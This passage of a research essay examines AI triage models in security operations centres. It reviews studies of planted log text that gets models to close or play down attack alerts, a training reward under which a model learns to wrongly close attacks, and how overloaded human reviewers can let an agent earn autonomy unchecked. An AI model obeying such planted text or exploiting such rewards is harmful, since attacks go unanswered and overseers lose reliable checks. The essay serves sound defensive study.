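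| Marking plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages look reassuring partly because they include attacks that rarely worked. Text that imitated encoded data never succeeded, and direct instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless. Against attacks that claimed false authority, the defence with the best average did worse than simple marking, so a SOC can't choose a defence by its average alone.

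Summaries were the weakest point. When an attack succeeded, the summary usually left it out or described it mildly, and seldom called the entry benign. A monitor that checks only for an explicit "benign" would miss nearly all of these cases, and a reviewer who relied on the summary could easily miss them too.

In both studies, believable context influenced the models much more than direct instructions did. The studies differ in how much the attacker depended on added text. Pandey and Bhujang's malicious entries contained recognisable attacks, and the model labelled none of them harmless when the added text was only an instruction. Many of Canale's attacks used valid accounts and ordinary tools, and Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 with no added text. A plausible story may be enough to get an attack dismissed when the evidence is ambiguous, but when the evidence is clear, the added text has to make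 the model discount it. Pandey and Bhujang used fixed text and did not test an attacker who learns from the model's answers, so their figures may understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 83.4 per cent against three production models without defences. The attacks had four aims, including hiding activity and creating false alarms. Layered defences cut success by 90.4 per cent, but 8.4 per cent of attacks still worked. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems instead of triaging alerts. These agents carried out between 0 and 86.2 per cent of planted commands, depending on the model. An organisation that changes the model in its triage system therefore can't assume that the old test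 results still apply.

### What a reward for closing alerts can teach

A SOC may also train its own triage model on past verdicts. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first training it to imitate correct verdicts (supervised training) and then using scores for its own answers to alerts to train it further (reinforcement learning).

When the training data covered every type of attack in the test, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 26.9 to 15.6 per cent in the single run Canale made. Canale then left some attack types out of the training data. After supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about these unseen types and 11 per cent of alerts about familiar ones. Reinforcement learning raised these rates in all six runs, to between 43 and 86 per cent for unseen types and between 14 and 34 per cent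 for familiar ones. By contrast, a second round of supervised training lowered them to 13 per cent for unseen types and 2 per cent for familiar ones.

The points may explain this. Leaving aside some smaller terms for citing the right evidence, the rewards were:

| | Close the alert | Send it to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity | +1 | 0 |
| Attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. A model that had learned this reward perfectly would close an alert it thought 39 per cent likely to be an attack.

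Canale presents this as a hypothesis, because the experiment could not show what probability the model assigned to each alert. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five had mixed results. Wrong closures of unseen types fell from 57 to 43 per cent in one pair of runs but rose from 68 to 70 per cent in another. This may be partly because the training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same alert. If those answers are of only two kinds, closing the alert and sending it to an analyst, a larger penalty changes nothing.

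The simulator always knew which closures were wrong, but a SOC has to discover them. Suppose that staff discover a share q of the attacks that the model wrongly closes, and that the rest count as correct. The average reward for closing becomes

(1 − p) + p(1 − q) − pq = 1 − 2pq

which beats 0.5p whenever p is below 1/(2q + 0.5). If staff discover every mistake, the limit is 0.4, as before. If they discover half, it is 0.67. If they discover fewer than a quarter, the reward favours closing even an alert that is certainly an attack. Canale did not test this case, but any system that learns from a track record with unchecked closures could face the same incentive.

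### Limits on what the model may close

The fixed policy in Canale's tests lets the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. The policy stopped Flash-Lite from erasing 6 of the 17 attacks that the model would otherwise have erased, but it added 4.6 false positives a day.

The confidence condition is the weaker of the two because it relies on the model's own answer. Every example in the training data for Canale's models had a confidence of 0.9, so the trained models always gave that value and the condition never stopped them. The risk score comes from the detection software, and the model's output can't change it.

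Canale then designed a complete pipeline around this limit. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as do alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 decides the rest and can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Three simulated two-day periods contained 209 attacks, of which the detection software found 127. Analysts received 102 of these (80 per cent) regardless of the model's verdict. The model decided the other 25 and dismissed none of them. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

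Gemini 4 still made mistakes. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each attack had at least one other alert that stayed open. The detection software passes some of the risk from one person or machine to others linked with it, so a single attack tends to raise several alerts. This redundancy also helped against the adaptive attacker, who tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, though seven is a small sample. In two of those attempts, the model closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but the attacker could not get another alert closed.

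A perfect score on 25 attacks is also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent under the formula for clean runs. When Canale generated three new periods after settling the design, Gemini 4 erased 4 of the 23 attacks that it decided, or 17 per cent. Its decisions could also change when the evidence was the same. When Canale rescored an eighth attack before adding any text, the model closed an alert that it had previously kept open.

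Limits on triage cannot help with attacks that never raise an alert, and 82 attacks in the first three periods raised none. The detection software found 88 per cent of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on but only 17 per cent of the others.

The policy also depends on a risk score that can itself go wrong. Each new signal raises the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w is the weight of the signal. Two signals with a weight of 0.7 bring the risk to 0.91, which is enough to bypass the model. In the version that Canale recommends, the weight is

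w = s/(1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's own score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A rule that fires once a day keeps 91 per cent of its score, and one that fires 300 times keeps 3 per cent. This is sensible, because a rule that fires constantly is mostly reacting to harmless events.

One of these rules flags programs that nobody in the company has run before. When Canale had the simulated company install 300 new but harmless programs a day, the rule became nearly useless, and detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 per cent. No attacker caused this drop, and like slow drift in a detector, it would leave no trace in the triage model's record. A separate classifier that examines the program files raised detection to 95 per cent with few false positives. But when the harmless programs came from an unfamiliar set of development tools, the classifier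 produced 57 to 539 false positives a day.

### Separating recorded facts from supplied text

A SOC could also separate the parts of a log entry that an attacker writes from the parts that the logging system records. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, do this for an agent that investigates visits to a decoy, a fake store of company files that no legitimate user has reason to open. They sort the fields of each event by origin:

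| Recorded by the cloud provider | Supplied by the visitor |
|---|---|
| Time, source address, access key, account identity, storage location, action, error code | Name of the file, user agent |

The system groups events into sessions by source address, access key, account identity and storage location. The provider supplies all four, so attackers can't change the grouping through what they write.

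Provider-recorded fields are harder to fake than free text, but attackers can still affect them by choosing how to behave. The system ends a session after 15 minutes without activity, and in one of the ten test scenarios a 20-minute pause made it report a single attack as two unrelated incidents, even though the provider had recorded every event accurately.

The prototype uses the separation only for grouping. Manivannan and Alharthi also specify that the system should shorten the visitor's text, neutralise special characters and clearly mark the text as data before the model reads it, but they have not built these safeguards. None of their ten scenarios tested hostile text, and they scored the results themselves. In the closest available test, by Pandey and Bhujang, marking the fields as untrusted worked fairly well against false authority, but attacks that imitated structure still succeeded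 against summaries 75 per cent of the time.

Removing the visitor's text would be safer for the model but would destroy evidence. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid following a planted instruction either by treating it as data or by suppressing it, but only treating it as data preserves the content. A test that checks only whether the model obeyed can't distinguish these two cases. Manivannan and Alharthi therefore want future tests to check both that the agent did not act on hostile text and that the text still appears in its report.

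Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless". If the system also records where each field came from, it could refuse to close an alert when the only support is the visitor's own account. The SOC can check a claim of planned maintenance, for example, against the company's own records. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* suggests giving triage agents access to records of approved maintenance and changes because some alerts remain ambiguous until somebody knows whether the activity was expected.

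## Alert flooding and the limits of human attention

A triage system that is not allowed to close doubtful alerts has to send them to people, who can examine only a limited number each day. An attacker can try to exploit this limit through alert flooding, which means causing so many alerts that staff miss the real ones or do not examine them properly.

Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) list three effects of alert flooding in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*. The detection software may run out of storage and stop logging. It may also have to raise alerts faster than it can pass them on, and so lose some or stop working. Finally, analysts may receive so much false information that they can no longer tell real attacks from false ones. Better hardware can ease the first two problems, but the third is harder to solve. In a companion paper, *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection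 Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin point out that ten times as many analysts would do at most ten times the work, and usually less, because they would have to coordinate.

Alert fatigue looks similar to a deliberate flood but can happen without an attacker. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) uses the term for what happens when false alerts overwhelm analysts, who then tend to miss real attacks. At one company in the study, one of several detection tools raised 15,060 alerts in a week from only six rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban et al., 2026) proposes three measures of fatigue: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift. A deliberate flood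 could worsen all three, so analysts can't tell from these measures whether an attacker is causing the problem.

### False alarms on purpose

Two tools, Stick and Snot, automated alert flooding in 2001, and the FBI warned about Stick before its release. The same year, Patton, Yurcik and Doss published *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, which gave what they call the first academic account of deliberately caused false positives. They tested Snort, an open-source detector that compares network traffic with known attack patterns. They showed that an outsider could set off nearly all of its several hundred alarms without carrying out a real attack.

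Patton and colleagues argued that, besides hiding an intrusion, such alarms could make an innocent party look like the attacker, discredit the detector's logs as evidence, or distort what an anomaly detector learns. They could also lead staff to dismiss a type of activity. If administrators repeatedly investigate the same alarm and find it harmless, they may start to filter it out and then miss a real attack that triggers it. This last possibility is the most relevant to a track record, because every "harmless" verdict was correct when the administrator gave it.

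The experiment tested only the software and involved no analysts, so the effects on people were predictions. As a defence, Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors check whether suspicious traffic belongs to a genuine two-way connection. Snort's developers added a check of this kind in version 1.8. Tedesco and Aickelin call it a definite improvement because it makes a flood harder to produce, but say it cannot cover every case.

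### Why most alerts are false anyway

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Axelsson worked out the consequences in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also raises an alert for 1 per cent of harmless events. In 10,000 events, it will raise one true alert and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

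In general, if b is the share of events that are attacks (the base rate), d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

When b is tiny, f has to be tiny too. With one attack in 10,000 events, the formula gives:

| False-positive rate | Real alerts, if the detector catches every attack | Real alerts, if it catches 70% |
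|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.001% | 90.9% | 87.5% |

Missing three attacks in ten makes much less difference than a tenfold change in the false-positive rate.

Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer installation that each day produced a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a detector once about half of its alarms were false. Axelsson based this estimate on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

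A flood of false alerts lowers the share of alerts that are real, even if the detector hasn't changed. In the first example, the detector raised about 101 alerts, one of them real. If an outsider caused another 900 false alerts, only one in about 1,000 would be real. An organisation that judged the detector by its share of real alerts would conclude that it had become ten times worse.

### Limiting the rate

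Tedesco and Aickelin propose a defence that combines a rate limit with alert correlation, which means grouping alerts that may belong to the same attack. The rate limit is a "token bucket", which gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full. Each alert uses one token to pass. Saved tokens allow a short burst, but during a long flood, alerts can pass only as fast as new tokens arrive. If the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains two a second, at most 140 alerts (20 + 2 × 60) can pass in a minute, however large the flood.

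A single limit for all alerts would be dangerous, because a flood could use up the tokens that real alerts need. Tedesco and Aickelin therefore use an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a particular network and what each step makes possible. Each step has its own bucket, so a flood of alerts about one step doesn't use up the tokens for the others. Alerts that match no step have a separate limit for each detection rule. The software also counts the alerts it holds back, so the log can show, for example, that an alert occurred 5,000 times.

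Tedesco and Aickelin tested this on a recorded flood of about 7,300 packets a second from a hacking competition. Alerts fell from 300,741 to 696, the logged data shrank from about 475 megabytes to 1, and processing took 31 per cent less time. But the recording contained no multi-step attacks, so the test could not measure whether important alerts survived the filter. They conclude that the filter does not miss key attacks, but they base this on the method's design rather than on the test.

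The method could lose a real alert. It treats all alerts in the same bucket as identical, which Tedesco and Aickelin admit is unrealistic. If a genuine attack and a flood concern the same step, the genuine alert may be held back and appear only as part of a count. The map also has to be complete, because an attack that uses a weakness missing from it gets only the cruder limit for each rule.

The defender can limit what analysts see without deleting the rest. In *Adaptive Alert Throttling*, a rate limit on its own cut 300,299 alerts to 109 and discarded everything over the limit. Tedesco and Aickelin calculated that keeping the first alert of each run, the number of repeats and the exact time of every repeat would take about 755 kilobytes, compared with 472,192 kilobytes for the full log. Analysts would see one entry per run and could expand it for the details. Information would be lost only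 if the alerts in a run differed, in which case the organisation would have to choose which details to keep.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed network alerts from the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. To reduce volume, the centre's monitoring tool merged alerts about the same scan (a search across many machines for a way in) into one summary that left out the list of machines. As a result, only 52 per cent of 14.4 million alerts identified a target. The researchers recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, but the centre could keep those logs for only two years.

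A security team can rank alerts instead of discarding some of them. Uetz and colleagues tested a method that ranks an alert higher if it is severe, rare or irregular in timing, or if it occurs close to many other alerts or to alerts of different kinds. Averaged over eight datasets, a randomly chosen real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when alerts were ranked by severity alone. The method needs no training data and very little computing power. But some of its assumptions are about accidental false alarms, such as that a faulty setting tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly. Someone who causes false alarms deliberately may not follow that pattern, so the 92 per cent figure may not hold during a flood. Low-ranked alerts may also go unread if the team runs out of time.

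*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models alert floods aimed at human attention. The simulated attacker mixes feints with real attacks, and the simulated operator's performance depends on stress and expertise. A learning algorithm makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that the operator can finish inspecting the others. This reduced the risk from the attack by up to 20 per cent, a modest gain that nobody has yet confirmed with real operators. Floods may also have a natural limit, because the most destructive ones in the model require too many resources from the attacker.

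### How much work SOCs have

In recent surveys, security teams cannot keep up with their alerts even on a normal day. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation receives 4,330 security alerts a day, has seven people to manage them and investigates 37 per cent. If those seven people spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated. A flood that doubled the number of alerts would halve the share they could investigate, unless they could recognise the flood and set it aside.

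SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) reports similar figures from a 2025 survey, in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025) found that false positives were the leading operational burden. These sources agree, but a company that sells AI for security operations paid for the Ponemon survey, and the first SANS paper also had a commercial sponsor. Both sponsors have an interest in showing that human teams are overwhelmed.

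The supercomputing centre provides better evidence because Yang and colleagues counted alerts in its logs. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its nine-person SOC received about 25,000 network alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 45 per cent of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day. The researchers sorted all the alerts from this period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
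| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that correctly triggered a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

In the largest group of alerts, the rule correctly detected the activity it was written to find, but the organisation had a good reason for that activity. SOC staff interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic also attributed most of their false positives to legitimate activity. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because somebody still has to know why the activity is acceptable.

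The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. A single break-in at the centre in November 2021 triggered 1,101 alerts, apparently almost all of the 1,114 in the first row. The first alert came two minutes after the break-in, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until about three and a half hours later. By contrast, network alerts could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues investigated.

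Outsiders caused some of the worst surges. In early 2018, a new variant of Mirai, malware that takes over devices and uses them to attack others, scanned the centre's network intensively. Alerts surged again in early 2022, partly because attackers were looking for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and partly because of the centre's own logging systems. The obvious purpose of the scanning was to find vulnerable machines. Yang and colleagues do not suggest that anyone meant it to bury other alerts, though it could have had that effect.

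This data comes from one research centre with an unusually open network and covers only one source of alerts. Better evidence from other SOCs is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had tested their methods in real operations. They also found persistent gaps in research on how well these methods withstand attackers.

### Real alerts that nobody acted on

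Several well-known breaches involved warnings that staff missed. In the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, security tools raised alerts before the attack succeeded, but the security operations center did not heed them. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a group of AI agents for alert triage, uses the case to illustrate the danger of "drowning in noise".

The breach of Capita, a British outsourcing company, is better documented. According to *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an announcement by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a high-priority alert appeared within ten minutes of the breach. Capita took 58 hours to respond appropriately, against a target of one hour. Since the software had already flagged the attack as high priority, better detection or ranking would not have solved the main problem. Capita's security operations centre was understaffed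 and had fallen well below its response targets in at least six months before the incident.

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, makes a similar allegation about the health insurer Medibank. The OAIC's *Medibank data breach alleged timeline infographic* states that security software sent various alerts to a security team's inbox around 24 and 25 August 2022, but that nobody appropriately triaged or escalated them at the time.

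None of these accounts describes an intruder causing an overload. At Capita, the staff shortage clearly came first, and the Medibank timeline includes no surge in alerts. The cases show that real alerts can go unanswered without a deliberate flood, but they don't show how often attackers use one. Deliberate floods would often be hard to identify, because a SOC that already receives thousands of false alerts a day may be unable to tell them from ordinary noise, even afterwards.

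### How overload affects autonomy

Overload can distort an AI system's track record because a hurried approval looks the same in the record as a careful one. The AWS scheme, for example, caps an agent's safety score according to how often operators reject its proposed actions. Suppose that 30 per cent of an agent's actions deserve rejection but it scores 100 on everything except safety. These numbers are only an illustration:

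| | Careful operators | Overloaded operators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad actions they notice | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all actions they reject | 24% | 6% |
| Highest possible safety score | 76 | 94 |
| Highest possible total | 95.2 | 98.8 |

The agent needs a total of 96 for full autonomy. Careful operators would keep it just below that level, while overloaded ones could let it reach 96 even though it behaves the same way. The scheme's audit record would not show whether the operator took five seconds or five minutes. Planted tests with known answers could reveal the problem if there were enough of them.

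The distortion can also work against the agent. If overloaded operators reject whatever they have no time to read, they may demote a system that was doing well.

Asking people to review more actions is not necessarily safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewers who tire and found that sending every action to a person was less safe than sending fewer.

Overload is also a reason to give the AI system more freedom, regardless of its track record. SANS Institute calculates that a medium-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each, and uses figures like this to argue for AI-assisted security operations centres (SOCs). In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 79 per cent of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow.

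The argument for automation is strong. If a team investigates only 37 per cent of its alerts, an imperfect triage model may be an improvement. In Canale's simulation, 56 to 69 per cent of detected attacks reached an analyst after triage. The comparison is rough, since a real team doesn't choose alerts at random and an attack may raise several. But it suggests that an organisation should compare a triage model with its staff's actual performance rather than with a careful review of every alert.

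Overload shows that the team needs help, not that the AI system is competent enough for a higher level of autonomy. It also makes evidence of competence harder to collect, because the people who would check the system's decisions are busy. Requiring a person to authorise each promotion offers less protection in this situation, since that person may be under pressure to clear the backlog. If an outsider caused the backlog, they have also influenced the promotion, even if they haven't changed any verdicts.

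A promotion made for this reason is difficult to reverse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists among its concerns "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Demotion can cause this saturation. Suppose the average organisation in the Ponemon survey let an AI system close 90 per cent of its alerts and then had to demote it. Nearly 3,900 alerts a day would return to the same seven people who could not keep up before, and an alert flood would add more.

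## Complacency after false alarms and quiet periods

Even reviewers with plenty of time may stop looking carefully because they have learned that they rarely find anything. Three separate effects can cause this. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond more slowly or less often to an alarm that has usually been false. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In automation complacency, people check a machine less because it has been reliable.

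Each effect would need different data from an attacker:

| Effect | What people experience | What changes | Data that could feed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf | Most alarms turn out to be false | They respond less to alarms | Harmless events that set off an alarm |
| Low prevalence | Threats almost never appear | They miss more of the threats that do | A long quiet period, or many extra harmless cases |
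| Automation complacency | The machine is nearly always right | They check the machine less | Easy cases that the machine handles correctly |

An organisation can't prevent all of these problems by making its machines more accurate. Fewer false alarms should weaken the cry-wolf effect, but people are prone to automation complacency when a machine seldom errs. A security operations centre could easily have all three problems at once if its analysts distrust a noisy detector, rarely see a real attack and rely on a triage system that is usually right.

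### A careful reviewer with the wrong base rate

Missing more rare threats can be perfectly rational. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, shows why. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to escalate an event. Let L be how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is an attack than if it is harmless. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the reviewer should escalate when

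L > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where p is the share of events that are attacks. The first bracket is the odds against an attack. If p is 5 per cent, the odds against are 95 to 5, or 19. If p falls to 0.1 per cent, they are 999. The costs haven't changed, so the reviewer should now demand about 53 times as much evidence.

This is the right response if attacks really have become that rare, but it causes problems if the reviewer wrongly believes they have. Suppose 10,000 events include 500 attacks, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer summarizes the evidence about each event in a score. The scores of harmless events follow a bell curve, and those of attacks follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations.

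| Believed rate of attacks | Evidence required (L) | Attacks missed, of 500 | False alarms, of 9,500 | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 0.19 | 17 | about 4,110 | about 5,800 |
| 0.1% (wrong) | 9.99 | 280 | about 150 | about 28,000 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and careful in both rows, but the wrong belief makes the decisions almost five times as costly. Telling the reviewer to concentrate harder wouldn't help much. The track record might even improve, because false alarms fall by 96 per cent and the extra misses may go undiscovered.

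A reviewer could underestimate how common attacks are after a quiet period, or after somebody sends in a large number of harmless cases. The extra cases would lower the average attack rate, so if they were indistinguishable from the others, a stricter standard for flagging attacks would be reasonable while they kept coming. The standard becomes a mistake if the reviewer keeps it after the extra cases stop, or applies it to a kind of event in which attacks are still common. Detectors that relearn what is normal can make much the same mistake. The evidence for a very low attack rate is also usually thin. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of no more than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases with no attacks.

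### How often people miss rare targets

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that, in later experiments, trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

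In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff reported that most of the extra misses of rare targets disappeared when volunteers could correct a hasty answer. This suggests that people had often noticed the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with displays that looked more like luggage X-rays, and people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore help with slips, but it probably won't do much for difficult judgements.

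*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, with a large average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. The formula predicts this pattern, and the data did not show it to be weaker in professionals than in novices. However, small studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Most of the experiments also used target rates of 2 to 5 per cent, so they provide little evidence about a workplace where one event in 10,000 is an attack.

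The effect was much larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of saying no. Without feedback, some classification tasks produced the opposite effect. As clear examples became rarer, people began to count more borderline cases as targets. If the same holds in a security operations centre, the feedback analysts get may make them more likely to dismiss real attacks, because they regularly learn that an alert they investigated was harmless but seldom hear about an attack they missed.

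People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of the misses. A reviewer whose mind wanders needs a shorter shift or a more varied job, rather than the better information that would help one who misjudges the attack rate.

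Only one of these experiments concerned security in office work. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job in which they handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Each person at that rate saw only about three attacks, so individual scores mean little, but the pattern across all three rates was consistent.

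Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". The more attacks an automatic filter removes, the worse people become at catching the rest. They also consider whether somebody could cause this deliberately, though in the experiment the researchers set the attack rates.

The paradox is a weak argument against filters, because people can miss a larger share of targets but fewer in total. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people would miss 35 of 500 targets in 1,000 displays when targets are common, but only 3 of 10 when they are rare. The effect does more harm to planning, because an organisation that tests its reviewers on cases full of attacks, then relies on them to catch the few that pass a filter, will overestimate how many they catch.

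### Checking a machine that is usually right

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and found that it appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about 33 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept switching between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

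This complicates graduated autonomy, which rewards steady performance, as the AWS scheme does with its consistency score. A predictable agent deserves some credit, but its predictability may make reviewers less likely to notice a failure. If so, later approvals of its work are weaker evidence than earlier ones, but the score counts them equally.

Evidence about people who supervise AI agents is newer and less precise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly have to approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

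Mitchell and colleagues also point to a possible feedback loop, since developers can use people's responses, including careless approvals, to train the next version of a system. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it can't show how many errors people miss for this reason. The 1993 experiment shows that a run of good performance can reduce checking, but no outsider chose its cases, so it doesn't show how easily someone else could arrange such a run.

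### False terrain warnings in aircraft

The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear. In 2009, Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in American air traffic control records, examining 495 automatic warnings that two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Of these warnings, 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings overall, but there was no sign that they ignored more of the real ones or reacted to them more slowly. They could often see a conflict coming for themselves, so people who have no independent view of the danger may behave differently.

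Pilots in cloud or darkness are often in that position. Most airliners carry an enhanced ground proximity warning system, which uses the aircraft's satellite location to check for high ground ahead and sounds a warning to pull up if the aircraft is in danger. Since about 2023, many aircraft have received counterfeit satellite signals that give them a false location, a practice called spoofing. This can set off the pull-up warning when an aircraft is cruising far above any mountain.

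OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, found that spoofing had risen from about 300 affected flights a day in early 2024 to 1,500 by the summer. False terrain warnings had become so common that crews distrusted them and reacted late. Some had stopped reporting spoofing because they saw it all the time. Others had missed valid warnings about something else among the many false ones, which is closer to overload than to distrust. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* adds that many crews were switching the terrain warnings off.

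In effect, these crews reduced the authority of a safety system that was working as designed, because someone outside the aircraft had fed it false data. This is the clearest real case of its kind, though the system is far simpler than an AI agent.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority found that false warnings outnumbered genuine ones by seven to one even before spoofing, FlightGlobal reported. The regulator worried even then that crews might react more slowly. But it put the total at only about 26 warnings per million flights, so a pilot who made 15,000 flights in a career would have less than an even chance of ever hearing one. That may be why trust stayed high for so long. Trust may depend more on how many false alarms people personally hear than on the share of alarms that are false.

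Pilots' representatives have since repeated the concern. The vice-president of the Dutch pilots' association said in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) that pilots who get used to discounting fake warnings might dismiss a real one. In 2026, the president of the international pilots' federation told ABC 17 News that the false warnings were "becoming normalized". Interference has also continued. According to provisional 2025 figures in IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft lost their satellite signal slightly more often that year than in 2024.

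All of this evidence about trust comes from what crews and their representatives said. The OPSGROUP survey drew almost 2,000 responses, and about 70 per cent of respondents rated their safety concern as very high or extreme, but people who worry about a problem are more likely to answer a survey about it. Nobody in these accounts timed crews' reactions before and after spoofing became common. Safety officials were calmer than pilots, and told The Wall Street Journal (2024) that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks.

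False alarms can also do harm when people believe them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, updated its advice after some pilots reacted to false warnings to pull up. One air traffic control centre reported to OPSGROUP that spoofing had caused 36 terrain warnings and 8 uncoordinated climbs in seven months. An unexpected climb can bring an aircraft too close to another above it.

The loss of trust appears to be a side effect. OPSGROUP attributes nearly all of the spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts and found no targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. IATA also names military forces as the main source of deliberate interference. These forces sent false signals on purpose, but nothing in these reports suggests that they wanted airline pilots to distrust terrain warnings. The case shows that false data from outside can change how people treat a warning system, but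 not that an attacker could cause that change deliberately and exploit it.

### Egypt's mobilisations before October 1973

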